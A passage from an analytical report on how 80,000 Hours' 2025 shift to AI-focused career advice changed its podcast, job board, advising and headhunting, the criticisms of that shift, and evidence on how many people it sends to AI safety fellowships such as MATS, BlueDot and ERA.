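Some of the new writing isn't meant to get people into full-time jobs. In *Feel powerless about AI risk?* (November 2026), Wiblin described seven projects for people who can't switch careers and argued that the public as a whole could influence AI even more than the companies do. Readers of that piece may do a lot of good without applying to a fellowship.

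The podcast changed more than any other service. Luisa Rodriguez, one of its hosts, said that only about 12 of the 38 episodes on the main feed in 2024, just under a third, focused on AI. (80,000 Hours' review counts 45 interviews that year, so the two figures must cover slightly different things.) She expected the share to rise to roughly 80% over the following two years, and said she was very sad to be doing less on subjects such as global health and the welfare of wild animals. Later in 2025, 80,000 Hours' *Changes to the 80k podcast* extended the 80% figure to "the foreseeable future". In an older listing, Wiblin and Rodriguez promised conversations about "the world's most pressing problems", which 80,000 Hours had changed to artificial intelligence by April 2026.

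80,000 Hours had decided on its video programme in mid-2024, before the announcement, but the channel it launched in July 2025 is entirely about AI. By May 2026 its most popular film had more than ten million views, according to Koehler (2026).

In March 2025 Conor Barnes, who runs the 80,000 Hours job board, said he would set a higher bar for listing jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change, and spend less time looking for them. He kept biosecurity, nuclear security and effective altruism organisations in scope because he thought they were all relevant if AGI was near. In July 2026 he stopped listing mid-career and senior jobs in the three areas he had cut back. 80,000 Hours now sends people who want such jobs to other boards, including Animal Advocacy Careers and Probably Good.

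Barnes still lists junior jobs in those areas, but he values them partly as training. Many global health and animal charities teach people to weigh evidence and think in probabilities, and he hopes some of those people will later move to AI. Under this policy, a first job at a malaria charity serves some of the same purposes as a fellowship. He acknowledges that the charities advertising these jobs see their value differently.

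80,000 Hours' stated policy on advising changed less. In March 2025, the head of the advising team said that advisers would still talk to people about any of its top problems, including animal welfare, but that people who weren't mainly interested in AI would face a higher bar (the answer is recorded in *Should EA group organisers still recommend 80k advising*). According to the current advising page, applicants should be open to the possibility of rapid AI progress, and the service is most useful to people who want to work on one of 80,000 Hours' priority problems, "especially mitigating risks from AI". 80,000 Hours also uses an automated system to review applications, based on more than 20,000 that its staff had assessed by hand. If the system predicts with high confidence that staff would reject an application, it can turn the applicant down without a person reading the form.

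The AI adviser has no such bar. JP Addison, who works on it, says in *AI Uplift for Careers* (2026) that it will help someone find a job in animal welfare if they ask for one. If they ask which cause to work on, it will bring up AI safety. It can also search the job board, so it may find a small or new fellowship that a human adviser has forgotten.

Headhunting needed the least redirection, because by mid-2025 it already served employers in AI safety and governance and related biosecurity work. The main change was in volume. The team ran 98 searches in all of 2023, and De Santis reports almost twice as many in a single quarter of 2026. That quarter, hiring managers also contacted about three times as many of the suggested candidates as in a typical quarter.

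### How much of this was new

80,000 Hours played down the shift, telling Forum readers that, at the most zoomed-out level, it "isn't that big a change" because the organization still helped people have an impact and still put AI first. This is fair for headhunting, and for advising, where staff were already giving priority to people interested in AI before the announcement. It is much less convincing for the podcast, which went from mostly other subjects to mostly AI, or for the website, where readers would no longer find new research on global health careers.

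Koehler defends the focus on AI by arguing that an organisation can't aim directly at "the good", so it has to pick something measurable that should lead there. 80,000 Hours used to aim at career changes into a range of important areas, and now it aims at careers that help AGI go well. In her view, it chose the new target for the same reason as the old one.

She has tried to build this into the website. Her team wants readers to learn how much could change because of AI and to move into better jobs, but also to pick up habits she associates with effective altruism, such as caring about the scale of a problem. She admits that this makes the site more complicated and will put some people off, but she accepts that because she worries about people taking any job with "AI safety" in the title without asking whether it helps. The same could happen with fellowships, since people can easily mistake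 a place on a famous programme for a good plan.

### The 2026 strategy and cause-neutrality

In its current strategy, 80,000 Hours gives three examples of risks it works on: AI systems that seek power against human wishes, extreme concentration of power among people, and biological threats that AI makes worse. It considers such issues the most pressing in the world "by a considerable margin". The list is broader than many people's idea of AI safety. MATS suits someone who wants to study misaligned AI, but a person worried about coups might do better at GovAI, and a biologist might not need an AI fellowship.

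The ranking of problems within AI isn't settled either. According to Koehler, Bowerman's top priority for several weeks was comparing problems such as AI-enabled coups, misalignment and the rights of digital minds to see where additional talented people would help most.

80,000 Hours also describes itself as "cause-neutral", although it spends nearly all its effort on AI. The term means that 80,000 Hours has no loyalty to AI as such, and would change its priorities if it stopped believing that AI was the most pressing problem. That belief rests on values as well as evidence, because 80,000 Hours gives great weight to the interests of future generations. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today could agree with every forecast and still rank AI lower.

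In 2025 Bowerman said that 80,000 Hours might change its focus on AI in response to news about where AI is heading or how well the new strategy works. He said his team would identify warning signs in advance, but he set no public thresholds and expected to need fairly strong reasons to change the overall approach. The 2026 strategy gives only a general condition for changing course. The most obvious trigger would be a long plateau in AI progress, which Barnes now thinks is very unlikely.

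80,000 Hours has mostly stopped researching careers outside AI, so it would find it harder to notice evidence that another problem had become more important, and would have to rely on other people's work. Barnes seems aware of this and gives it as a reason to keep listing jobs in global priorities research and in building effective altruism, because someone has to keep asking where people can do the most good even if 80,000 Hours is committed to its current answer.

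Koehler has said that if AI turned out to progress slowly, 80,000 Hours' reputation would suffer and it would probably have less impact, but the world would be better off. She expects she would still be glad to have stated an uncertain view openly. Critics think the possible losses go well beyond reputation.

### What supporters expect for the fellowships

A supporter would expect the change to help fellowships in several ways, and the evidence for them varies a lot.

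The simplest argument for concentrating on AI is that it leads to better advice. Writers who cover a single field can keep up with which programmes exist and whom they suit, and 80,000 Hours has published its lists of technical and policy programmes since announcing this focus. Testing whether the advice works better would require comparing what readers did before and after the change, for instance how many applied to a suitable programme and got in.

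Supporters also expect more people to see AI openings on the job board. 80,000 Hours reports that since the 2025 announcement, about 88% of the board's users have clicked only or mostly on roles relevant to transformative AI, and 8% only or mostly on other roles. This strongly suggests that cutting the other listings will disappoint few current users. But it is weak evidence that the shift caused the interest in AI roles, because the board was giving them more prominence at the time and there is no earlier figure for comparison. The clicks also include some on senior jobs that no newcomer could get.

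The third hope is that advisers who spend all week talking about AI will get to know the fellowships and the people who run them. This is plausible, but nobody appears to have tested it. Callers gave high ratings in 2024, but that was before the announcement, and advisers were already favouring people interested in AI. The AI adviser averages 6.0 out of 7 from 911 ratings, but it asks for a rating only after its fourth message, so people who gave up sooner aren't counted. Addison and colleagues test whether it avoids empty encouragement when a user rightly suspects that a job is out of reach. Avoiding such encouragement is useful when advising people applying to MATS, where most applicants are rejected, but it isn't evidence that the adviser picks the right programme.

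80,000 Hours has its best results in headhunting, where it tracks who gets hired. By mid-2025 it had counted 24 placements, 15 of them from that year. The timing fits the supporters' case, but the team also automated its searches in April 2025, which would have allowed many more searches under the old strategy too. The placements are also jobs rather than fellowships, so they help fellows who have finished their training more than people deciding whether to start.

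80,000 Hours' early assessment, in its mid-2025 review, was that the shift had "gone well internally". Staff seemed more energetic and excited, and teams had changed their priorities. A motivated team may well give better advice, but these observations don't measure what happened to the people who took it.

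## The case against narrowing the advice

Most of the commenters who objected to 80,000 Hours' March 2025 announcement didn't dismiss AI risk. One of the first, who posts as zdgroff, works on AI full-time but thought a central effective altruist organisation shouldn't stake so much on a single problem. Others liked the new focus but thought it belonged at a different organisation, or at least on a different website.

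### People who arrive for something else

Håkon Harnes, who is active in effective altruism in Norway, asked whether 80,000 Hours was closing off a common route into AI safety. People typically join the movement through a cause that is easy to grasp, such as global health or animal welfare, and only gradually take an interest in AI. If the first thing they see is an argument about AI that strikes them as speculative, they may leave before then, and 80,000 Hours could lose future AI safety researchers.

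A commenter named Romain cited his own experience. He found 80,000 Hours while looking for a career that would do good, and was fairly sure he would have skipped a site about AI careers. He kept reading, came to see existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster) as a top priority, and gave the largest share of his 2024 donations to AI. He also managed the French translation of the 80,000 Hours guide. Brewer and Nanda also started elsewhere before coming to AI safety.

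These stories all come from people who stayed. zdgroff also cited a survey in which about 30% of effective altruists said they wouldn't have got involved if the movement hadn't focused on their top cause. The survey had a much larger sample, but respondents were guessing what they would have done and answering about the whole movement.

Student groups may also send fewer people to 80,000 Hours. Noah, an organiser at the University of Chicago, said his group used to end its introductory programme by asking everyone to sign up for an advising call, but would now probably send them elsewhere. A former organiser there described the calls as "a powerful carrot", even though few applicants got one. 80,000 Hours suggested that groups offer students several advising services and warn them about its focus. Another organiser planned to keep assigning the career guide. He had met a passer-by who knew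 of 80,000 Hours because a professor with no connection to effective altruism had assigned a reading from it.

Staff at 80,000 Hours conceded that narrowing the advice could lose readers. Chana Messinger, who had recently joined, said that losing people at this early stage was "definitely a hit", though she thought the change was worth it overall. She also doubted that AI would keep seeming abstract to newcomers, now that it is everywhere. Koehler agreed that the audience might shrink, but hoped to attract older people and others who respond to urgency. Cody Fenwick accepted that reaching fewer of the usual readers "might even reduce our impact on AI", but said a broad approach would also miss people, because there were audiences 80,000 Hours had never reached.

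Neither side had figures that could settle this. Much depends on how long the indirect route takes, and Brewer's took several years. If transformative AI arrives by 2031, few people who come today because they care about malaria nets will have time to change their minds, train and do much useful work. If it arrives in the late 2030s, many will have time, which makes Harnes's objection much stronger.

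### A trusted name and a separate brand

Harnes also asked why 80,000 Hours hadn't created a separate brand for AI careers to keep its own reputation as a more "neutral" adviser. He expected old articles about many causes to confuse people when they appeared next to new ones about AI. A commenter called Rocky wanted an AI-focused sister organisation for much the same reason. 80,000 Hours had spent thirteen years building trust, name recognition and a strong position in search results, and Rocky didn't think smaller advice services could quickly replace them.

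Koehler preferred a single website. She also said that creating a new organisation would take a lot of work at a time when 80,000 Hours considered the change urgent. Fenwick didn't rule out a second site, but he said the main decision was how to use the staff and website they already had, which a new name wouldn't settle.

This is a strong reply to part of the proposal. A new brand wouldn't have given 80,000 Hours any more writers, so if the same people had moved to an AI site, the original site would have kept its reputation and existing articles but gained little new research. Keeping up research on both sites would have meant paying for a second team. But a separate name could still have made the organisation's views clearer to readers, which was Harnes's other concern.

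Another commenter argued that at least one effective altruist organisation should give career advice across causes, and that 80,000 Hours should do it because it is the best candidate. Someone replied that the same argument applies to AI careers, since there should be a strong organisation for those right now and 80,000 Hours is the best candidate for that too. If its staff only have time for one of these jobs, the choice should depend on which gap someone else could fill sooner. One commenter pointed out that career advice isn't a natural monopoly and that Probably Good and Animal Advocacy Careers already exist. Nick Laing, one of the most persistent critics, called such organisations "minnows" next to 80,000 Hours.

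80,000 Hours may also not have been very neutral before, since it had ranked AI first for nine years. Noah and his fellow organisers were already uncomfortable presenting the calls as advice on every kind of career. One commenter said there had at least been an impression of openness before, and that sending students there now would feel like "a bit of a bait and switch". Another replied that the announcement was a substantial improvement because people could now make an informed choice.

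80,000 Hours kept its general brand and planned to test different ways of presenting its new focus to users. By September 2026, its website menu had "Career guide" and "AI careers" side by side, and its list of problems included two links labelled "Why focus on AI". Someone who comes to read about factory farming can still do so, and can easily find the argument for focusing on AI. This preserves some of the indirect route that Harnes worried about, but also the mixture of old and new that he expected to confuse people.

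### Whether the question is settled

The most serious philosophical criticism came a little later, in Matt Reardon's *The soul of EA is in trouble* (2025). Reardon thinks the core of effective altruism is comparing problems and ways of solving them, and that 80,000 Hours used to do this for people choosing careers. He wrote that 80,000 Hours, with its new strategy, was "effectively saying the analysis is done".

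He accepts that organisations can gain a lot by dropping the effective altruism label and working with a wider range of people. But he worries that people who adopt AI safety as a means to doing good will gradually treat it as the goal. He compares this to someone who decides that a particular house or job will make them happy, then pursues it for so long that they forget why they wanted it. He also thinks that comparing causes can lead a particular person to a different choice. Someone with a great talent and enthusiasm for helping animals might do more good in that field, and an advocate for animals might find a mistake in the case for AI safety.

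Reardon uses BlueDot as an example of what can go wrong. He says the most accessible summary of AI risks in its curriculum covered discrimination, copyright and malfunctioning self-driving cars before the dangers he considers most important. He had more than once met someone who had finished the course but seemed unaware of existential risk. A few conversations can't show how common this is, but if it is common, 80,000 Hours and BlueDot could send more people into AI safety without adding many who work on the problems that led 80,000 Hours to focus on AI.

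Koehler shares several of his worries. She defended the new target as a proxy for the good, as the old one was, but flatly denied that the analysis was finished. She said that working out which problems within AI matter most would be very hard, and that the field needed people to keep thinking critically about it. She would also like to see more research comparing causes.

This is a good answer about choices within AI, which Bowerman had spent weeks comparing. It is less convincing about the choice between AI and everything else, since Bowerman's comparison didn't include factory farming and 80,000 Hours has largely stopped researching careers outside AI.

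zdgroff questioned the ranking itself. He suspected that putting existential risk above every other problem requires longtermism, the view that affecting the far future is a moral priority. It might even require "fanatical" reasoning, where a tiny chance of an enormous benefit outweighs a near-certain large one. Koehler replied under 80,000 Hours' announcement that the risks from AI are high enough to make fanaticism unnecessary, though people might need to care somewhat about future beings. Greg Colbourn, another commenter, thought even that was too much philosophy, because anyone can want to avoid being killed by an AI.

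Colbourn gives a good reason to work on AI, but zdgroff was asking whether AI should come first. Someone can badly want to survive and still think that the next pound or graduate would do more good in animal welfare. 80,000 Hours needs to show that AI should come first, because it is moving nearly all its new effort to that one problem.

### People with other moral priorities

Even if 80,000 Hours ranks career paths correctly by its own values, the ranking could be wrong by someone else's. A person who thinks the suffering of animals alive now matters most may already have been on an excellent path. If 80,000 Hours draws her into an AI safety fellowship, it counts that as a success, but by her original values it is a loss, because animals have one fewer advocate. Laing thought the announcement could feel like a kick in the teeth to people in global health and animal welfare who share the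 movement's principles but doubt the value of AI safety work.

Niel Bowerman told Laing that he had come to effective altruism through global health and was "incredibly grateful" for work in that field. He didn't want anyone doing it to feel bad about 80,000 Hours' conclusions. Fenwick added that the case for saving lives from malaria is as good as ever, because those lives matter whatever happens with AI.

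The objection is weaker when someone changes her mind after hearing both sides. Judged by her present values, she has lost nothing, and people are entitled to change their values. The objection is stronger when someone drifts into AI because that is where the jobs, calls and new articles are. 80,000 Hours reduces that risk by sending people to other job boards and letting its AI adviser help with any cause, but a student who doesn't yet know what she values may not look for those alternatives.

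Some critics disagreed about what counts as a good outcome for AI. One commenter feared that if humans kept control of superintelligent AI, they might continue eating meat and make hundreds of trillions of animals suffer. For someone who believes this, a fellowship on keeping AI under human control could make things worse. Fenwick replied that 80,000 Hours talks about making AGI "go well" partly because it worries about locking in harmful values, and that such risks are within its scope. But he had no settled view on how likely these outcomes are or how to prevent them.

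Geoffrey Miller had a different objection. He saw no credible way for AGI to go well and wanted 80,000 Hours to campaign to stop its development. He also thought 80,000 Hours had done a lot of harm by encouraging young people to join AI companies in the hope of making them safer. An 80,000 Hours staff member replied that finding out how a pause could work would be in scope, but that the staff were less pessimistic than Miller and thought the world was unlikely to stop developing AGI. Many MATS mentors work at AI companies, so if Miller is right, a larger supply of fellows could give those companies respectability without making anyone safer.

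Other people accept the argument for working on AI safety but still shouldn't do it. One commenter expected to be decent at the job but was "pretty sure it would totally fry my nerves". The reply was that this is one reason 80,000 Hours doesn't recommend AI to everyone.

### Announcing first and discussing afterwards

Several people minded how 80,000 Hours made the change as much as the change itself. One young organiser complained that 80,000 Hours had given no warning and held no public consultation, although many student groups had built their introductory programmes around its material. The organiser wondered which large organisation would be the next to change so suddenly.

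Messinger was reassured that 80,000 Hours had been discussing the shift for more than a year, though she hadn't taken part in the decision. Conor Barnes said he had spoken to lots of people about how it should affect the job board. So the decision wasn't hasty, but because these conversations were private, they didn't give student groups or smaller charities time to prepare. Fenwick said publishing the strategy would let others assess it and coordinate their plans. That's true, but they could only start after 80,000 Hours had decided.

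A few months' notice would have been more useful than a long public consultation, which might well have ended in the same decision. Probably Good could have prepared for new readers, and the Chicago group could have found other advisers before its next programme. One commenter who broadly accepted the shift also wanted more notice, but recognised that AI was moving quickly.

Laing was more upset by the tone. He was sure the staff had considered the likely harm to the community, and couldn't understand why the announcement said so little about it. 80,000 Hours largely agreed with him on this. Bowerman apologised and said he wished he had done more to reduce the hurt. Koehler, who had reviewed the text, said she had concentrated on making it clear and succinct and should have done more to show the downsides.

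### A public promise to change back

One reader wanted 80,000 Hours to state the exact conditions under which it would return to covering many causes, such as investment in AI falling below a set amount or AI models failing to reach a set benchmark by 2030. The reader hoped this would reassure people working on other problems that AI wouldn't dominate the movement permanently. 80,000 Hours planned to revisit its priorities after 2025 but published no such conditions.

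So far, AI progress has given it no reason to use them. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd checked about 18 months of forecasts and found that nearly all had been too slow, including several of his own. In August 2025 he had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It had reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, around 2054. Todd says AI seems to have solved one in September 2026 and had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October.

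Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours and wrote its March 2025 article on whether AGI could arrive by 2030, so he is not a neutral judge. But other people can check the benchmark scores, and he reports what he got wrong. He also notes that AI hasn't yet had large effects on GDP or employment, which he had expected.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, found similar evidence. It spent 11 weeks examining research at Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI itself. It acknowledges in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration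 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, which is a serious limitation. But even the lowest estimate is slightly faster than the earlier pace.

A promise to reverse if progress stalled would therefore not have changed anything by late 2026. That doesn't make the promise a bad idea, since it would have placed little burden on 80,000 Hours and was meant to protect other causes if progress stalled later. 80,000 Hours called AGI by 2030 plausible, not certain, so the absence of AGI by then wouldn't by itself be a reason to change course. A rule based on several years of slow progress would make more sense.

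Most of the other objections also apply when AI progress is fast. zdgroff pointed out in 2025 that AGI could be getting closer without the case for an existential risk getting any stronger. Benchmark scores also don't measure whether 80,000 Hours is good at getting people into useful work, or whether its narrower message attracts more of them than it puts off. A public threshold for the organization's own effectiveness would be harder to write than one for AI progress, but more useful now.

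### The fellowships and the wider movement

Two objections bear most directly on the supply of fellows. People who arrive for other causes may stop reading, and student groups may stop recommending 80,000 Hours. The argument over a separate brand also bears on supply, since a different name might have kept some of those readers. Reardon's BlueDot example is about what newcomers understand when they arrive, not how many there are.

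The rest of Reardon's criticism concerns effective altruism as a whole, as do the complaints about moral priorities and consultation. The proposed promise to reverse was also meant mainly to protect other causes. Even if fellowships filled every place, the movement could lose the habit of comparing problems, or people in global health could stop feeling welcome. Abi Olvera (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* that the public already judges effective altruism by its loudest minority and associates it with claims that AI will kill everyone, a view many members don't share. One careers website can't be responsible for all of that, but a prominent organisation that still gave equal attention to malaria and animals might have helped correct the impression.

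80,000 Hours' decision to narrow its advice could be good for the fellowships and bad for effective altruism. A senior staff member at the Centre for Effective Altruism said in a comment on the announcement that they were sad such a strong team would do less to look after the movement, but excited to see what it could achieve with more focus.

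## How many people reach the fellowships through 80,000 Hours

If 80,000 Hours loses readers by narrowing its advice, the loss to fellowships depends on how many fellows it was sending them. BlueDot, Coefficient Giving and 80,000 Hours have all published figures that help estimate this number, though each asked different people a different question. MATS has published a lot about its applicants, but little of it covers this.

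### Where BlueDot's participants came from in 2024

BlueDot asks everyone who applies for a course where they heard of it. Adam Jones (2024) sorted the answers for the March 2024 alignment course into rough categories in *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*. Among the people BlueDot accepted, 15% had heard of the course from 80,000 Hours, through its website or advisers. About 20% had heard of it through the wider effective altruism community, and another 20% through what Jones calls "generic referrals". MATS, GovAI, the Atlas Fellowship and two makers of YouTube videos together accounted for 5%, and search engines for 8%.

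That made 80,000 Hours the largest single organisation in the breakdown. It accounted for a quarter of the people who came on someone's recommendation. Recommendations brought in 51% of applicants but 60% of those accepted, so BlueDot accepted people who came on a recommendation at about 1.4 times the rate of everyone else.

BlueDot also accepted an unusually high share of applicants from 80,000 Hours. It doesn't consider the source when choosing participants, unless an applicant mentions it in their main answers, so the higher rate should mostly reflect the applications themselves. The last column of this table shows how many applicants BlueDot would need from each source to fill 15 places at these rates.

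| Source | Accepted | Participants with a high-quality project | Applicants needed for 15 places |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours | 58% | 16% | 26 |
| LessWrong | 63% | 30% | 24 |
| LinkedIn advertising | 14% | 0% | 107 |

Filling 15 places through 80,000 Hours takes about 26 applications (15 ÷ 0.58). Filling them through LinkedIn adverts would have taken about 107 (15 ÷ 0.14), which means reading some 80 more applications.

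Bad adverts caused some of this gap. BlueDot accepted very few people from LinkedIn that spring, so the percentages are unreliable. It used completely different advert designs for its next course, and Jones (2024), in *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*, puts their cost at £75.83 per application and £227.59 per accepted application. That implies that BlueDot accepted about a third of the applicants from LinkedIn, and at that rate 45 applicants would have been enough to fill 15 places. 80,000 Hours is still well ahead, but by much less.

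The comparison also favours 80,000 Hours because someone who finds BlueDot on an 80,000 Hours reading list has probably already read an argument for working on AI risk, while someone who clicks on a LinkedIn advert may never have thought about it before. 80,000 Hours itself spent $4.8 million on social media adverts and YouTube sponsorships between 2023 and mid-2025 to find readers. It then cut back because it found that its adverts weren't attracting especially promising people as cheaply as it wanted. If one of those adverts led someone to 80,000 Hours and then to BlueDot, Jones's breakdown would list 80,000 Hours as the source and omit the advert.

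80,000 Hours does less well on projects. BlueDot counts a project as "high-quality" only if it is original, well explained, useful to other people and directly relevant to AI safety. The rate for 80,000 Hours was 16%, close to the roughly 15% for everyone on the March course, although Jones describes the rates for 80,000 Hours and LessWrong as higher than usual. Multiplying the two rates gives about nine such projects per 100 applicants from 80,000 Hours and about nineteen per 100 from LessWrong. Jones suspects that LessWrong's users are used to doing small research projects and writing them up. Career stage may matter too, because 27% of PhD students produced a high-quality project and only 6% of postdocs and professors did. A source that sent more PhD students would therefore look better for that reason alone.

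The acceptance rate is also a poor guide to what people will do on the course. BlueDot's most favoured applicants were only slightly more likely than the rest to produce a high-quality project (14% against 12%), though discussion leaders recommended them about twice as often. Jones thinks BlueDot may have accepted more people from 80,000 Hours and LessWrong because they had already thought about how they could help and tended to share its view of the problem. This helps someone applying to a fellowship that asks similar questions, but it doesn't show that they will be a better researcher.

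Jones gives percentages but not the number of people behind them, so the 15% can't be turned into a headcount. The figure comes from one round of one course, so applying it to the more than 10,000 people who have taken a BlueDot course, to get about 1,500, wouldn't be reliable. It is also out of date, as it comes from March 2024, before 80,000 Hours announced its focus on AI, launched its AI video channel or published its lists of training programmes. Jones's review of the June course compares different adverts but doesn't repeat the breakdown by source.

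After their BlueDot course, some of the 15% will have gone on to MATS or GovAI, and others will have returned to their jobs. MATS and GovAI were also sending people to BlueDot.

### What people in the field say influenced them

In 2023, the Coefficient Giving team that Bergal works on asked 329 people who were further along what had shaped their careers. It had run a similar survey in 2020. One question asked for the four influences that mattered most to their current path. People answered in their own words, with responses such as "my partner" and "inherent curiosity". The team sorted the answers by hand into categories that Bergal admits are somewhat subjective.

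University groups were the most common answer, named by 82 people (25%), and 80,000 Hours was second, with 66 (20%). Effective altruism conferences were named by 38 people, and 37 named the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on AI risk. Only six people named MATS and five named the online AGI Safety Fundamentals course, about 2% each.

The team surveyed people who were doing valuable work on global catastrophic risks, or who seemed relatively likely to, rather than a random sample of people in AI safety. Some worked at AI companies or at important technical, policy and training organisations, and others were early in their careers but looked promising. A funder is more likely to know of people in the same circles as its grantees, and in 2023 many of those circles were effective altruist. That probably raised the figures for both student groups and 80,000 Hours. With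 a random sample of this size, the 20% would have a margin of error of about four percentage points either way, but the way the team chose people could easily have shifted the figure by more than that.

Coefficient Giving also had a stake in the answers, because it ran the survey partly to find out whether its grants to organisations like these were working. Bergal reports that 60% of respondents named at least one programme or organisation that her team was funding, and she uses this to argue that more people should do such work. Some respondents may have hoped for a grant themselves. But the survey asked an open question, which is harder to slant than a checklist of grantees, and respondents had to think of 80,000 Hours unprompted.

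About 20% of respondents named 80,000 Hours, but its share of the credit is much smaller. Each respondent could name up to four things, so there were at most 1,316 answers. If everyone named four, the 66 mentions of 80,000 Hours made up about 5% of them. Someone who named 80,000 Hours may also have named a student group, a friend and a book, and the survey gives no way to divide the credit between them.

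Nearly all of Coefficient Giving's respondents could have read the 80,000 Hours website, but few could have been to MATS, so the figures also don't show that 80,000 Hours was ten times as influential as MATS for the people each had reached. 80,000 Hours had been giving advice for about twelve years by then, while MATS had begun in late 2021. MATS says the 72 replies to its survey of early alumni came from 46% of the alumni of its first four programmes, which implies only about 157 alumni by the end of summer 2023.

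The main difficulty in counting people who reach fellowships this way is that 80,000 Hours can strongly influence a career that never includes a fellowship. For example, an article might have persuaded someone to study computer science in 2015, or an adviser might have encouraged her to apply for a job. The survey suggests that 80,000 Hours had mattered to a substantial minority of the people Coefficient Giving most wanted to see in the field. It is a separate question how many of those 66 people had done a fellowship and whether 80,000 Hours had any part in it.

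### Placements from the job board

80,000 Hours comes closer to counting fellows through its job board, because it tries to find out who got the positions it listed. By mid-2025 it knew of 142 people who got opportunities through the board in 2024, and another 40 in 2025. It thinks the true number could be up to three times as high, because news of placements arrives late and many people never report back, which would mean as many as 426 in 2024. People clicked through to vacancies more than 960,000 times that year, so even the highest estimate is less than one placement for every 2,000 clicks.

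80,000 Hours then surveyed 91 of the organisations and learned of around 181 new placements, according to its update for the second half of 2025. It had previously known of almost the same number for the whole of 2024 and the first part of 2025. Some of the new placements may be from earlier years, but finding so many in one survey supports its belief that it had been missing many placements.

The survey also asked about the quality of applicants. Among the 45 organisations that gave usable answers, people from the job board made up about 20.8% of top candidates. That is impressive for a free website, if it is typical. But the figure leaves out about half of the organisations surveyed, and those that keep good records of where applicants come from may not be representative. The figure is also not a share of the people hired, because an organisation can have several top candidates for one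 position.

The board was also sending more weak applicants than in 2024, which 80,000 Hours calls "quality dilution". Organisations didn't seem to mind much, since their median satisfaction score stayed at 8 out of 10. BlueDot had a similar experience with Rational Animations, a YouTube channel that recommended its course. BlueDot accepted only 15% of the people who came that way, but 45% of those it accepted missed no more than one session, compared with about 30% of participants overall. A source that sends many unsuitable people can still be worth having if the programme can screen them without much effort.

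These totals don't count fellowships separately. 80,000 Hours uses "placement" for volunteer projects and grants as well as jobs. Its chart of placements from 2018 to 2025 puts fellowships, including MATS and Horizon, in an "other" category with contractor roles, volunteer positions and scholarships. The number of fellowship places it has heard about through the board is therefore lower than the total for that category.

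The 2025 review also sorts placements by organisation, but someone placed at MATS isn't necessarily a fellow. MATS also employs research managers and operations staff, and 80,000 Hours lists jobs of that kind. A count of fellows would have to exclude these staff.

Even an exact count of fellows who came through the job board would measure only part of what 80,000 Hours does. It would miss people who followed a link from a career review or applied because an adviser suggested it on a call. It could also include someone who had long wanted to do MATS and only used the board to check the deadline.

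### What the fellowships know about their applicants

MATS could answer much of this question from its own records, because every fellow has filled in its application form. MATS (2026) analysed its selection process in 31 studies of applications from five cohorts. The studies are dated 10 May 2026 and have no named author. The writer used anonymised application records and wanted to improve selection for autumn 2026. A remark about saving a problem "to project memory" suggests that an AI assistant did some of the work.

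None of the eight studies listed in MATS's *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* (2026) or the nine in its *Part B — 10.0 process & design questions* (2026) looks at where applicants heard of the programme. They cover questions such as whether a coding test predicts success, how much referees count and whether applicants used AI to write their answers. MATS may well ask people how they found it, but these studies don't use that information.

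MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (2026) is the nearest thing to a history of the program's recruitment, and covers applicants' numbers, education and whether they are still studying. For summer 2026, 2,210 people completed an application, up from 1,296 for the previous cohort and 1,454 for the one before that. The earlier fall weakens the case for crediting the increase to 80,000 Hours' focus on AI, and rapid progress in AI could explain the increase just as well. The commentary says the share of applicants with only a bachelor's degree has grown, but the accompanying table shows it falling from 44% to 35%.

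MATS asked applicants which AI safety courses and research programmes they had taken part in, which could have shown how many came through BlueDot. But according to MATS's *B3 — Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* (2026), the form swapped the follow-up questions, so people who said they had been in a research programme were asked about courses, and vice versa. The names they gave are therefore unreliable for anyone who hadn't ticked both. Even a working form would not have shown who had suggested BlueDot to an applicant.

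The same study contains some indirect evidence about people from 80,000 Hours. Applicants had to rank various risks from AI, and MATS scored each ranking by how closely it matched a reference answer. Mentors wanted to work with 15.1% of the applicants who scored in the top fifth, but only 3.8% of those in the bottom fifth. The number of types of AI safety activity an applicant had taken part in made almost no difference. Regular readers of 80,000 Hours have seen many arguments about which AI risks matter most, and if they tend to agree with MATS, they should make up a larger share of its fellows than of its applicants. This would fit Jones's explanation for their success at BlueDot.

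Repeat applications are another complication. About a quarter of the applicants for summer 2026 had applied to MATS before. Mentors ranked 15% of these returning applicants (86 of 567) and 6% of first-time applicants (102 of 1,633), so nearly half of the people they ranked had applied before. When asked where they heard of MATS, returning applicants could truthfully say that they already knew of it. MATS would have to check their first applications to find out what originally led them there.

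For summer 2023, MATS experimented with outreach by posting on Twitter, getting a mention on Rob Miles's YouTube and TikTok channels, and making more effort to reach AI safety student groups. In comments on the Effective Altruism Forum that spring, MATS said it had expected weaker applicants as a result but hadn't yet seen a large influx from these sources. It promised updated applicant statistics once applications closed. Rocket, Gil and colleagues (2023) later reported 461 applicants and acceptance rates that ranged from 0% to 31% depending on the mentor. Those rates give some indication of how selective the mentors were, but not of whether the YouTube mention worked.

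ERA, the Cambridge fellowship that Brewer attended, received 631 applications for its summer 2023 programme and took on 31 people. ERA says applicants had most commonly heard of it through personal connections and various effective altruist sources. It also found that each source's share of the fellows was close to its share of the applicants, so applicants from different sources were about equally likely to get in.

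ERA's numbers are too small to tell whether they really contradict BlueDot's results, where acceptance ranged from 14% to 63%. If a source sent 15% of ERA's applicants, we would expect four or five of the 31 fellows to come from it, and seven could easily be luck. ERA also covered climate change, biosecurity and nuclear risk that year, and fewer than half of its applications were for AI.

MATS made 126 offers for summer 2026. If 15% of those people had heard of MATS from 80,000 Hours, as at BlueDot in 2024, that would be about 19 people. There is no strong reason to expect the same share, though, because many MATS applicants have been around the field for some time and are more likely to say they heard of it from a friend, a mentor or BlueDot. Those answers could leave out a large part of 80,000 Hours' contribution.

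### Heard from, influenced by and placed by

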